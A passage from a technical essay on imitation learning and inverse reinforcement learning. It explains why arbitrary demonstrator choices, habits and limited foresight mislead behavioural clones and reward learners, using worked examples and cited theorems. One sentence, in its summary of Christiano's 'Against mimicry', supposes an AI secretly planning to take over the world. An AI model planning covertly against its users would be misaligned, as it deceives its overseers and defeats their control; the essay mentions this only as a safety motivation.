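The previous action is an especially common cue, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses it. If a demonstrator tends to go the same way for several trips before changing, a clone whose input includes its last trip may learn mainly to repeat it. Its first arbitrary pick then affects many later ones.

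As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then choosing which subset to use. They choose it either by asking the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies would act differently, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. In the braking example, either method should identify the pedestrian as the input to use. At the fork, the two methods can give different results. Asking the demonstrator would show that the sun makes no difference to them, which only restores the even split and its average of 0.59. Comparing rewards could favour a policy that happens to go left more often.

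Later methods use other evidence about which inputs matter. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human was looking. *CUPID* (2025) finds the demonstrations that cause a trained policy to fail and removes them. In its bookshelf test, a robot should have pulled a book out vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top, but it often pulled horizontally regardless when the background was white. Success rose from 44% to 84% after the data were rebalanced. Gaze recordings can help a cloned policy pick up what the demonstrator based a choice on, but they won't help much when the choice was arbitrary. CUPID's approach is more promising in that case because it starts from the robot's failures.

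### What an imitation error costs

How much any of these errors matters depends on the value gap. The *performance difference lemma* makes this exact:

J(demonstrator) − J(clone) = expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

J is a policy's average total reward. The states s_t and actions a_t occur when the clone is in control. V(s) is the value of following the demonstrator's policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy, not the demonstrator's estimate of that value.

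The lemma holds because control can pass from the demonstrator to the clone one step at a time, and each handover changes the expected total by that step's term in the sum. Once the clone controls every step, these changes add up to the difference between the two policies' expected totals.

At the fork, V is 0.59, so going right loses 0.59 and going left gains 0.59. A clone that copies the even split exactly neither gains nor loses on average. The next table shows what happens if a clone takes one action ten percentage points less often than the demonstrator. The third column is the average increase in log loss per decision.

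| State | Clone's error | Extra log loss | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical branches | Left 40% instead of 50% | 0.020 | 0 |
| The fork | Left 40% instead of 50% | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| The immediate prize | Prize 78% instead of 88% | 0.033 | 0.20 |

The loss is the same at the fork as at a choice between two identical branches. If the left branch gave a reward of 2,000 instead of 2, the error at the fork would lower the reward by 118, but the extra log loss would still be 0.020. The loss also penalizes errors that increase the reward. A clone that went left 60% of the time would earn 0.12 more than the demonstrator, but further training would push it back to 50%. Reweighting the loss, as Ciftci and colleagues do with SCRIM, makes errors in critical states count for more, but someone must first identify those states.

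### The price of learning from random picks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the lemma to work out how many recordings a clone needs. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone falls short of them by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trips, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies that the training can choose among, one of which must be the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator acts randomly, the main term in the bound becomes, up to a constant factor,

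√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where σ² is the expected sum over all steps of (V(s) − Q(s, a))² when the demonstrator is in control. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many recordings with a deterministic demonstrator and a hundred times as many with a random one. Foster and colleagues prove that on some tasks no imitation algorithm can avoid the slower rate, even one that can question the expert during training. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports the same contrast across other analyses, with an exception for tasks with a small, finite set of states.

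σ² measures only randomness that affects the result. It is 0 for two identical branches, however randomly the demonstrator picks, and 0.35 at the fork. (Karino and colleagues' importance score for the fork was also 0.35, because the two measures agree when the demonstrator takes every action equally often.) After 100 recorded trips, the clone's estimate of how often the demonstrator goes left will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. At the fork, that error changes the clone's average reward by about 0.06. With identical branches, the estimate is just as inaccurate, but the error doesn't affect the average reward.

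*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that experts can act randomly when several actions are equally good, and that cloning then needs more data. By Foster and colleagues' formula, the clone needs most of that data to match the frequencies rather than to earn the reward. Harmless picks can also make cloning harder by enlarging the set of candidate policies, which has to include the demonstrator's own way of breaking ties. If a task has 1,000 states with two equally good options, and the demonstrator has a fixed habit in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of habits, so log|Π| is at least 693, even though every pattern earns the same reward.

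These guarantees are most useful when the imitator chooses from a list of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that small copying errors can grow exponentially over time when actions are continuous and the dynamics are unknown.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, propose learning which answers are correct instead of modelling which one the demonstrator will give. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct written solutions, and a learner only needs to produce one.

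A policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still get new questions wrong. Suppose there are two theories about which answers are correct. Under the first, only 0 is ever correct, and under the second, 0 and 1 are both always correct. The demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to the demonstrated questions and 1 to every new question fits the demonstrations perfectly, and all its answers are correct under the second theory. If the first theory is true, the policy gets every new question wrong.

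The paper's method starts with a list of theories and gives each an equal weight. For every question, it chooses the answer accepted by theories with the most total weight. After receiving the demonstrator's answer, it discards every theory under which that answer is wrong. It then doubles the weight of each remaining theory under which the method's answer is wrong. The total weight never grows, while every wrong answer doubles the weight of the true theory, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of theories. With 1,000 theories, the method makes at most nine mistakes, even though it gets no feedback on which of its answers are wrong.

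This works for a finite list of theories. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) get less encouraging results for classes of theories that may be infinite. A demonstration shows that one answer is correct, but not whether others are too. If a question can have up to ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error rate of ε can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, compared with 1/ε if the teacher revealed every correct answer. With up to three correct answers, cutting the error rate to a tenth could take a thousand times as many demonstrations.

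Sometimes no number of demonstrations is enough to learn to answer new questions reliably. In one of the paper's examples, under every theory but one, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. Under the remaining theory, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. Checking answer 1 once would settle whether it is safe to use. But if the demonstrator happens never to give answer 1, the learner can't tell these cases apart.

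In these examples the demonstrator's answers are always correct, which isn't true at the fork. Joshi and colleagues have a version of their method for demonstrators who make mistakes, but it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, which at the fork means 0.59.

### One fixed pick instead of many

Engineers often make a trained policy take its most probable action every time rather than act with the frequencies it learned. At the state with the immediate prize, this raises the clone's average from 1.76 to 2, because the clone takes the prize on every trip instead of 88% of them.

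Zhang and colleagues tested the effect in chess by training models to predict the next move in games between people rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. When the models almost always took their most probable move, the 1,000 and 1,300 models played at a rating of about 1,500. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. The 1,500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on, which Zhang and colleagues link to less variety in its data.

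At the fork, the demonstrator picks at random with equal odds, so the majority choice is no guide to which way is better. A hundred such picks split exactly evenly only 8% of the time, so one way will usually lead by chance. If the record shows 52 trips one way and 48 the other, a clone that always takes the more likely option will follow the majority on every trip and earn either 1.18 each time or 0 each time.

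Before anyone looks at the record, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected reward is still 0.59, but the risk is much greater. Over 1,000 runs, independent coin flips average 0.59 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, because good and bad picks nearly cancel out. The clone's average has a standard deviation of 0.59, about 30 times as large. If 1,000 nurses pick arms arbitrarily, roughly half the patients get the better arm, if there is one. If a robot trained on those nurses always uses the same arm, either all the patients get the better arm or none do. It also becomes harder to find out which arm is better, because no patient gets the other one.

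A fixed pick is harmless when the options are equally good. In the tissue-grasping task, one policy that Datres and colleagues trained collapsed to a single way of grasping but still succeeded 85% of the time. Training on preference comparisons can also reduce variety, and whether that does harm again depends on whether the options are equally good. But neither the frequencies nor the fixed pick shows whether a given loss of variety is harmless.

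### When the closest imitation always fails

So far the clone has been able to do whatever the demonstrator did. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what happens when it can't. He thinks imitation is attractive for safety because a perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't secretly plan to take over the world unless its user would. But machines and people have different abilities, and most realistic systems can't match human behaviour exactly.

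In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time; otherwise, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the person does.

Christiano argues that, by many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. For example, engineers might maximize the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing on a given trial. Stacking slowly never matches, because the person never does it. If the robot fails with probability f, the chance of a match is 0.05 × f, which is highest when f is 1. Log loss also favours failure, since failures are the only part of the person's behaviour that the robot can make more probable.

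Some measures of similarity are less extreme. *Total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is 0.95 whether the robot fails 5% of the time or always. But a robot that never fails scores 1, the worst possible value, because it never does anything the person does.

Foster and colleagues' guarantees don't rule this out, because they assume the clone can reproduce the demonstrator's policy. The engineers want the robot to match the person's success, which matters here, but not their speed, which hardly does. Measuring how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the person's doesn't distinguish between the two. The demonstrations never include the result Christiano calls the right one, stacking the blocks slowly and successfully.

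In response, he proposes having the robot maximize something, even if the aim is still to imitate people. It could maximize the quality of outcomes, using a reward function from inverse reinforcement learning, or a human rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater who cares about getting the blocks stacked would presumably score a slow but successful attempt much higher than a perfect imitation that ends with the blocks collapsing.

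Christiano calls this a sensible response and the only one researchers really understood when he wrote. But he worries that maximization can cause its own problems, which he would like to avoid, so he thinks it is worth spending some time trying to fix direct imitation.

In the two-branch example, maximization would be ideal if the reward function were right, because the system would go left every time and earn 1.18. But inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour, and at the fork the demonstrator goes each way equally often.

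## What inverse reinforcement learning concludes from an even split

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for rewards that would make the recorded behaviour sensible, and there are always many. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally. A reward function then explains the behaviour if, in every state, the action taken is worth at least as much as each alternative. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any behaviour, because all actions tie. To choose among the rewards that pass, they suggest preferring one under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

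Even this early version of IRL cannot represent a demonstrator who picks arbitrarily between options with unequal results. It assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally, so if they sometimes go left and sometimes right, both choices must have exactly the same value. This rules out the true reward in the two-branch example, where left is worth 1.18 more than right at the fork.

### One free number per state

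Most current methods use the softmax choice model instead, which allows for mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy under this model. They assume that the learner has unlimited data, so it knows the policy π, and that it also knows the discount factor γ, the temperature λ and where each action leads. Their Theorem 1 applies to any policy that gives every action some chance. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function f produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state s:

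f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

Here s′ is the next state and E[v(s′)] is its average value after action a. The value of a state includes a bonus of λ times the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which makes random behaviour optimal in this model. When only one action is possible, the bonus is zero.

Under the softmax rule, λ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − v(s), the action's value minus the state's value. Replacing Q(s, a) with f(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] and solving for f gives the theorem's formula.

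Proving that any v is allowed takes more work. Suppose you choose any v, compute f from it and calculate the true values under f. Cao and colleagues show that the largest amount by which a true value exceeds your v is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, that amount can't be positive. The same argument shows that no true value is below your v, so the true values are the ones you chose.

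Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. The two-branch example has eleven states (the fork and five on each branch) and twelve rewards, since only the fork offers two actions. The demonstrations supply one number, the probability of going left, so eleven remain free.

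Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ only through their choice of v. If Φ is the difference between the two value functions, the rewards differ by

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

This is called *potential shaping*, after a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues. Each time the person moves from a state s to the next state, the reward increases by Φ(s) and decreases by the next state's Φ, discounted. Over a whole trip, these changes cancel except for the starting state's Φ, which is the same whatever the person does. For example, a reward of 1.18 immediately for going left and nothing later produces the same policy as a reward of 2 at the end of the branch.

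Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that behaviour shows a learner which actions look better than others in the same state. But no amount of data can show how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find one further ambiguity when rewards can depend on the next state as well as the action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 in one and 0 in the other produce the same behaviour as a reward of 1 in both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions. There too, the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or in situations the expert has zero probability of reaching.

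### Every fitting reward makes the branches equal

All this freedom might seem to leave room for the truth at the fork. It doesn't, because potential shaping changes the values of both actions in a state by the same amount. The gap between them stays fixed, and the record determines it:

Q(left) − Q(right) = λ × log(π(left) / π(right)) = log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

The table lists four rewards that fit an even split, followed by the true reward. At the fork, a reward at the end of a branch is discounted to 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of its full value.

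| Reward function | Going left | End of left branch | Going right | End of right branch | Total for left | Total for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| A prize on each branch | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| One prize and a cost | −1.18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true reward (does not fit) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

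When v is zero everywhere, the theorem gives the logarithm of the policy as the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls this a particularly simple member of the set of rewards that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that anyone who has trained a behavioural clone can therefore solve the unrestricted IRL problem by taking the logarithm of the clone's policy. Such a reward can't contain any information about the fork that the clone lacked.

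More elaborate training doesn't add the missing information either. Adversarial IRL trains one network to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the system's own, and uses that network's output to improve the system. The method is meant to separate an action's immediate value from its later value. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly, the network's score for each action equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking it. At the fork, the demonstrator takes each action half the time, so both score −0.69.

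The fourth reward in the table contains the real prize. To make it fit, the learner has to add a penalty of 1.18 for going left, as if the demonstrator disliked that direction just enough to cancel out the prize. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the learner's description of the situation leaves something out, the learned reward can absorb the person's beliefs or constraints. Here the penalty reflects the demonstrator's ignorance but looks like a dislike of going left.

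Engineers often reduce the ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. The fork then gives the same reward whichever way the demonstrator goes, so any difference in value between the two choices must come from the branches. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward fits only if differences in future value account for every difference in the policy. An even split means the policy does not differ between the two choices, so the branches must have equal value from their first step. The learner can still vary when the rewards arrive. For example, it could put 2 at the end of the left branch and 1.8 one step earlier on the right, since both are worth 1.18 when discounted back to the fork. The true values at the first step are 1.31 and 0.

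Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant added to every state. Suppose the result of every action is certain, and call two states linked if different actions in some third state can lead to them. The reward is then recoverable if chains of links connect all the states. The two-branch example fails this condition because nobody makes a choice along the branches. Adding enough choices to meet it would help only with the timing. If a state-only reward fitted the resulting behaviour at all, the learner would find only one answer, which would still make the branches equal.

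Economists more often fix one reward per state in advance, called an anchor. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was the cost of a new engine. Kang considers an anchor harmless because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. An anchor doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, so the disagreement matters mostly for interpreting the reward or using it in another environment.

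At the fork, the formula can give the wrong reward even when the anchors are correct. Suppose the engineer correctly fixes the reward for going right at 0 and enters the true reward for every step along both branches, including the prize of 2. The only unknown is then the reward for going left, which should be 0, but the formula gives −1.18.

### More data, more confidence

Identifiability theorems describe how much ambiguity remains if the assumed choice model is true. They don't cover cases where the model is false and the true reward lies outside the set of rewards that fit. The demonstrator at the fork isn't a softmax chooser with full foresight, so collecting more trips makes the learner more certain that the branches are equal without bringing it closer to the truth.

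Suppose a learner considers only two possible value gaps, 0 and the true 1.18, and starts with even odds. If it assumes the demonstrator has full foresight, it expects a gap of 1.18 to produce 77% lefts. When the trips split evenly, the odds favour a gap of 0 by about 5 to 1 after 10 trips, 27 to 1 after 20, and nearly 15 million to 1 after 100. With the correct model of the demonstrator, the odds would stay even in all three cases.

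The same thing happens if the learner estimates the gap directly. After 100 evenly split trips, the estimate is 0 with a standard error of 0.2, and after 10,000 it is still 0, with the standard error down to 0.02. Correcting a wrong temperature wouldn't change the estimate, since the estimated gap is the temperature times zero.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a cautious way to handle the remaining ambiguity. They note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the demonstrations and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing whatever does best under the worst reward in that set. They also calculate how bad that worst case is, and call the result the uninformativeness of the data for the task.

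Suppose we want to estimate how much better always going left is than always going right. The difference is 0 under every reward that fits the softmax model, so the cautious answer is 0 and the calculated uninformativeness is 0, the best possible score. The actual error is 1.18 because the true reward isn't one of those that fit the model, so being cautious about the ones that do fit doesn't help.

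Lazzati and Metelli's framework also allows a weaker assumption, that the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by at most some amount t. At the fork, the demonstrator earns an average of 0.59 out of a possible 1.18, so the true reward belongs to the set if t is at least 0.59. At t = 0.59, the gap could be anything from −1.18 to 1.18. The cautious estimate is still 0, but the possible error is now 1.18, so the engineer can correctly conclude that the data don't show which branch is better.

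In the state with the immediate prize, where the demonstrator takes the prize 88% of the time, this weaker assumption allows any gap from about −0.7 to 5. The learner can therefore no longer conclude that the prize is good, even though the demonstrator knew that it was. The engineer also has to choose t without knowing how much the demonstrator is missing.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for mistaken demonstrators in another way. It assumes that some reward close to the true one explains their behavior, which covers people who are slightly wrong about the goal or whose choices are noisier than the learner expects. Under this assumption, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would. The assumption is reasonable for small misunderstandings, but any reward that explains the even split has to remove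 the entire 1.18 advantage of going left. At the fork, the assumption therefore holds only if a reward that differs this much from the true one still counts as close.

An even split can also be evidence about beliefs instead of rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 otherwise) and infers servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances of winning. An engineer who knew about the prize could reason the same way about the fork and conclude that the demonstrator doesn't expect to gain by going left. Standard IRL rules out this inference by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs about where actions lead are correct.

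### When a poor fit gives a warning

IRL has one advantage over cloning at the fork, but only if the engineer restricts the reward. Suppose the learner knows where the prizes are and has to find only the value of a prize, which must be the same everywhere. It has 100 trips from the fork, split evenly, and 100 from the state with the immediate prize, where the demonstrator took the prize 88 times.

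The demonstrator's choices at the prize state fit a value of 2 and those at the fork fit 0, so the best compromise is about 1.2. This compromise comes from the usual way of fitting such models, which *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes as adjusting the reward until the model collects each rewarded feature as often as the demonstrator did. Here, the model matches the demonstrator's discounted total of prizes but gets the choices at each state wrong. It predicts that the demonstrator takes the immediate prize 78% of the time instead of 88%, and goes left at the fork 68% of the time instead of 50%.

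A system that maximizes this reward goes left on every trip, which is correct. What the demonstrator showed about prizes in one place carries over to another where they couldn't see the prize. But the arbitrary picks still make the prize look less valuable than it is. With 10,000 trips from the fork and only 100 from the prize state, the estimate falls to 0.04, and a penalty of 0.03 for going left would be enough to make the system go right.

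The poor fit also gives the engineer a reason to question the model, because a prediction of 68 lefts when the record shows 50 is too far off to be chance. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives a similar example from simulated driving around cones and parked cars. The researchers generated behaviour from drivers with limited attention and fitted an IRL model that assumed unlimited attention. Even with an extra reward term and an adjustable discount rate and amount of randomness, the best-fitting policy was much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

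But an engineer can easily remove such a warning by making the reward more flexible. At the fork, adding a separate reward for going left is enough. The learner then gets a perfect fit by setting the prize at 2 and the reward for going left at −1.18. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that some reward always fits a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even when the choice model is wrong, but that this reward need not be the demonstrator's own. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the choice model unless the engineer restricted the reward enough that the fit could have been poor.

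The restriction in this example also depends on knowing that the left branch ends in the same kind of prize. In the vaccination example, an engineer would have to know that the nurse cares about antibody levels months later, and which arm produces higher levels. Someone who already knew that wouldn't need the nurse's demonstrations to choose an arm.

### Habits that look like preferences

A habit leads the same model to the opposite mistake. Suppose a nurse gives 20 injections, all in the left arm, because of where the chair stands. Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly, because the recorded probability of using the right arm is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add half an observation to each count. The estimated gap at a temperature of 1 is then

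log(20.5 / 0.5) = 3.7

By this measure, the nurse's preference for the left arm is nearly twice as strong as the demonstrator's preference for the prize worth 2. If the nurse had used the right arm twice in 20 injections, the estimate would have been log(18.5 / 2.5) = 2.0. The estimate also grows with the length of the record, reaching 7.6 after 1,000 injections in the left arm, although the nurse cares no more about the arm than before.

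After 20 recorded injections, a robot that maximized this reward would pass up an advantage worth 3 to keep using the left arm, whereas the nurse would switch as soon as somebody moved the chair. Shrinking all large estimates towards zero wouldn't solve the problem, because a nurse who checks the label on the vial before each of 20 injections produces the same 3.7, and that habit matters a great deal.

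*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly excludes demonstrators who never vary, because a learner needs the randomness in the softmax model to measure how strong a preference is.

Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, which supports a weaker conclusion from a habit. If the demonstrator chooses the left arm 20 times out of 20, it follows only that the left arm is at least as good as the right, so a reward of zero for both still fits. But they also suggest choosing, among the rewards that fit, those that make the observed action look much better than the alternatives. Under that rule, the habit is again taken as evidence of a strong preference.

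Skalse and Abate analyse a version of the perfect-optimality model in which the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. In that version, a learner can conclude that the right arm is worse if the nurse never uses it. Skalse and Abate prove that if optimal demonstrators choose among their best actions in any other way, a learner can't infer the full set of optimal policies from their behaviour. So a learner using the perfect-optimality model can work out which actions are best only if it assumes that demonstrators never settle on one of several equally good options. If the arms are equally good, the nurse did settle on one of them. If they aren't, the nurse may have settled on the worse one.

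### If the aim is only to copy

This may not matter if the goal is just to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the softmax model is true and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits unlimited data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the stronger result that, under the maximum-entropy form of the model, any fitting reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the demonstrator's own reward. There is then no need to identify which fitting reward is the true one.

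The reply is right about ambiguity. At the fork, the learner may settle on no prizes, two prizes, or one prize and a penalty. If the system then acts by the softmax rule at the same temperature, each of these rewards reproduces the even split and earns 0.59, as a clone would. IRL is therefore no better or worse than cloning for someone who wants only a faithful copy.

But the theorems also require the choice model to be true, which Skalse and Abate themselves call unrealistic. When it is false, the agreement among the rewards that fit the demonstrations is misleading, even if the environment stays the same. Here they all give a difference of 0 between always going left and always going right, but the true difference is 1.18.

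People who use IRL also usually want more than a copy of the demonstrator's behavior. Cao and colleagues describe the purpose as predicting what people will do in other settings, which requires knowing their actual rewards. Even with unlimited data and a correct choice model, recovering those rewards may take observations from more than one environment or discount factor. Others want a system that maximizes the learned reward so that it avoids the demonstrator's mistakes. With an exact tie at the fork, maximizing the reward doesn't favor either branch. With a 52–48 record, the estimated gap of 0.08 makes the system always choose the more common branch, as does a clone that always takes its most probable action.

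A small known benefit can then do more harm than the tie. Suppose the right branch uses less fuel, and the engineers add 0.1 to the reward for going right. As with Savage's bonus, the demonstrator would go right only slightly more often, earning 0.61 on average. A system that believes the branches are otherwise equal goes right on every trip and earns 0.10.

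## Demonstrators who do not see far enough ahead

A learner that wrongly assumes full foresight at the fork can also misjudge choices that the demonstrator understood perfectly well. When it had to fit a single prize value R to 100 trips from the fork and 100 from the state with the immediate prize, its best compromise was about 1.2 instead of 2. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, finds this R by maximizing the logarithm of the record's probability:

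88 log σ(R) + 12 log(1 − σ(R)) + 50 log σ(0.59R) + 50 log(1 − σ(0.59R))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the softmax probability of taking an option worth x more than the alternative. The first two terms come from the prize state. The last two come from the fork, where five steps of discounting reduce the prize to 0.59R. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

(0.88 − σ(R)) + 0.59 × (0.50 − σ(0.59R)) = 0

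The solution, R = 1.24, is low enough to cause mistakes in other tasks. Suppose that in a later task, taking the immediate prize means losing 1.5 in reward. The prize is still worth taking because it gives 2, and the demonstrator would take it about 62% of the time. A system that maximizes the learned reward would never take it, so it would do worse than the demonstrator at a choice where the demonstrator could see everything that mattered.

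The model predicts too few choices of the near prize and too many of the distant one. This is a sign of limited foresight, since the same error would be expected if the demonstrator gave distant rewards less weight than the model assumes.

### A short horizon is different from steep discounting

An engineer who noticed the pattern might lower the discount factor. With only these two states, any factor below about 0.5 fits almost perfectly, because it makes the distant prize nearly worthless at the fork. The estimate of the prize then returns to about 2. But a factor that low also implies that the demonstrator hardly cares about a reward three steps away, when they ignore only rewards five or more steps away.

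Choices at an intermediate distance can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the record also has 100 trips from a third state, where one action leads to the prize in three steps and the other leads to nothing. The prize is worth 0.9³ × 2 = 1.46 to the demonstrator there, so they choose it 81% of the time. The table compares the demonstrator with two fitted models that assume ordinary discounting.

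| | Demonstrator | Discount factor fixed at 0.9 | Discount factor fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the immediate prize | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Takes the prize three steps away | 81% | 74% | 70% |
| Takes the prize five steps away | 50% | 70% | 62% |
| Value of the prize | 2 | 1.45 | 2.17 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

Fitting the discount factor reduces the mismatch, but a mismatch as large as the one that remains would arise by chance less than once in a thousand records. Ordinary discounting reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion at every step. The demonstrator's weights fall gently for four steps and then drop to zero, which no single discount factor can reproduce.

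### Preferences that change as time passes

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out what behaviour reveals about people who weigh the future in other ways. They replace γᵗ with a general *discount function* d(t), the weight a person gives to a reward t steps away. The weight d(0) is 1, and later weights can be anything from 0 to 1. Besides ordinary, or exponential, discounting, their examples include

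hyperbolic discounting: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

bounded planning: d(t) = 1 for t up to n, and 0 after that

Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. The demonstrator at the fork combines exponential and bounded discounting, with d(t) = 0.9ᵗ for the first four steps and 0 after that.

Unless a person discounts future rewards exponentially, their preferences can reverse just because time has passed. In Skalse and Abate's example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Going home at any point gives 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

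Such a person's choice depends on whether they expect the reversal. A *naive* person chooses the plan that looks best now without realizing that they may not follow it, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* person predicts that they won't exercise and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a third type, the *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. A learner that assumes the wrong type can make odd inferences. If it treats a naive buyer as sophisticated, it has to conclude that the buyer likes paying for memberships.

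The demonstrator at the fork is inconsistent in the same way. They value the left branch at 0 before entering it and at 1.31 one step later, when the prize is within four steps. All three types would still behave alike there, because no choices remain after the fork.

To allow for mistakes, Skalse and Abate apply the softmax formula to the action values each type of person calculates. Even if the learner knows the right type and discount function, unlimited data from a naive or sophisticated person leave one number per state undetermined, much as in Cao and colleagues' theorem for ordinary discounting. This ambiguity does more harm when the person and the system weigh the future differently.

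Suppose a person first chooses between A and B, and only A leads to a particular second state. They give half weight to rewards one step away. If the reward for taking A rises by 10 and the reward for every action in the second state falls by 20, the changes cancel for this person, since 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. Their choices in the second state also stay the same, because every action there loses the same amount. Their behaviour therefore can't show which version of the reward is right. However, a system with a discount factor of 0.9 calculates 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so it would switch to B if A had been better by less than 8.

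Skalse and Abate's Theorem 9 generalizes this to any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, as long as actions have some effect on which non-final state comes next. If the person's weight on rewards one step away differs from the system's discount factor, for every reward function there is another that explains the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under ordinary discounting.

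This theorem doesn't cover the demonstrator at the fork, whose weight on rewards one step away is 0.9, the same as the system's, but Theorem 8 does. It applies if the person's weights depart from exponential discounting at any distance the environment's size allows, but it guarantees only that the problem arises in some environment. The two-branch example is one such environment, so even with a correct model of the demonstrator's foresight, the learner can't determine which branch is better.

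### When the model is slightly wrong

Engineers rarely know exactly how a person weighs the future. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate calculate how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the learned reward becomes unreliable. They show that a learner using the softmax model is sure to find the optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. The fork doesn't meet this condition because left and right are equally frequent but only left is best.

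Ranking all policies correctly, including the poor ones, is harder. If the learner uses the softmax model, an error in the temperature does not affect the ranking, but any other error can. Under the model that assumes perfect optimality, any error can lead to wrong results, even if the learner only needs to find the best policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. They measure error as the distance between two reward functions, from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the greatest distance possible. They consider 0.5 very large because two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same result holds if the learner is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

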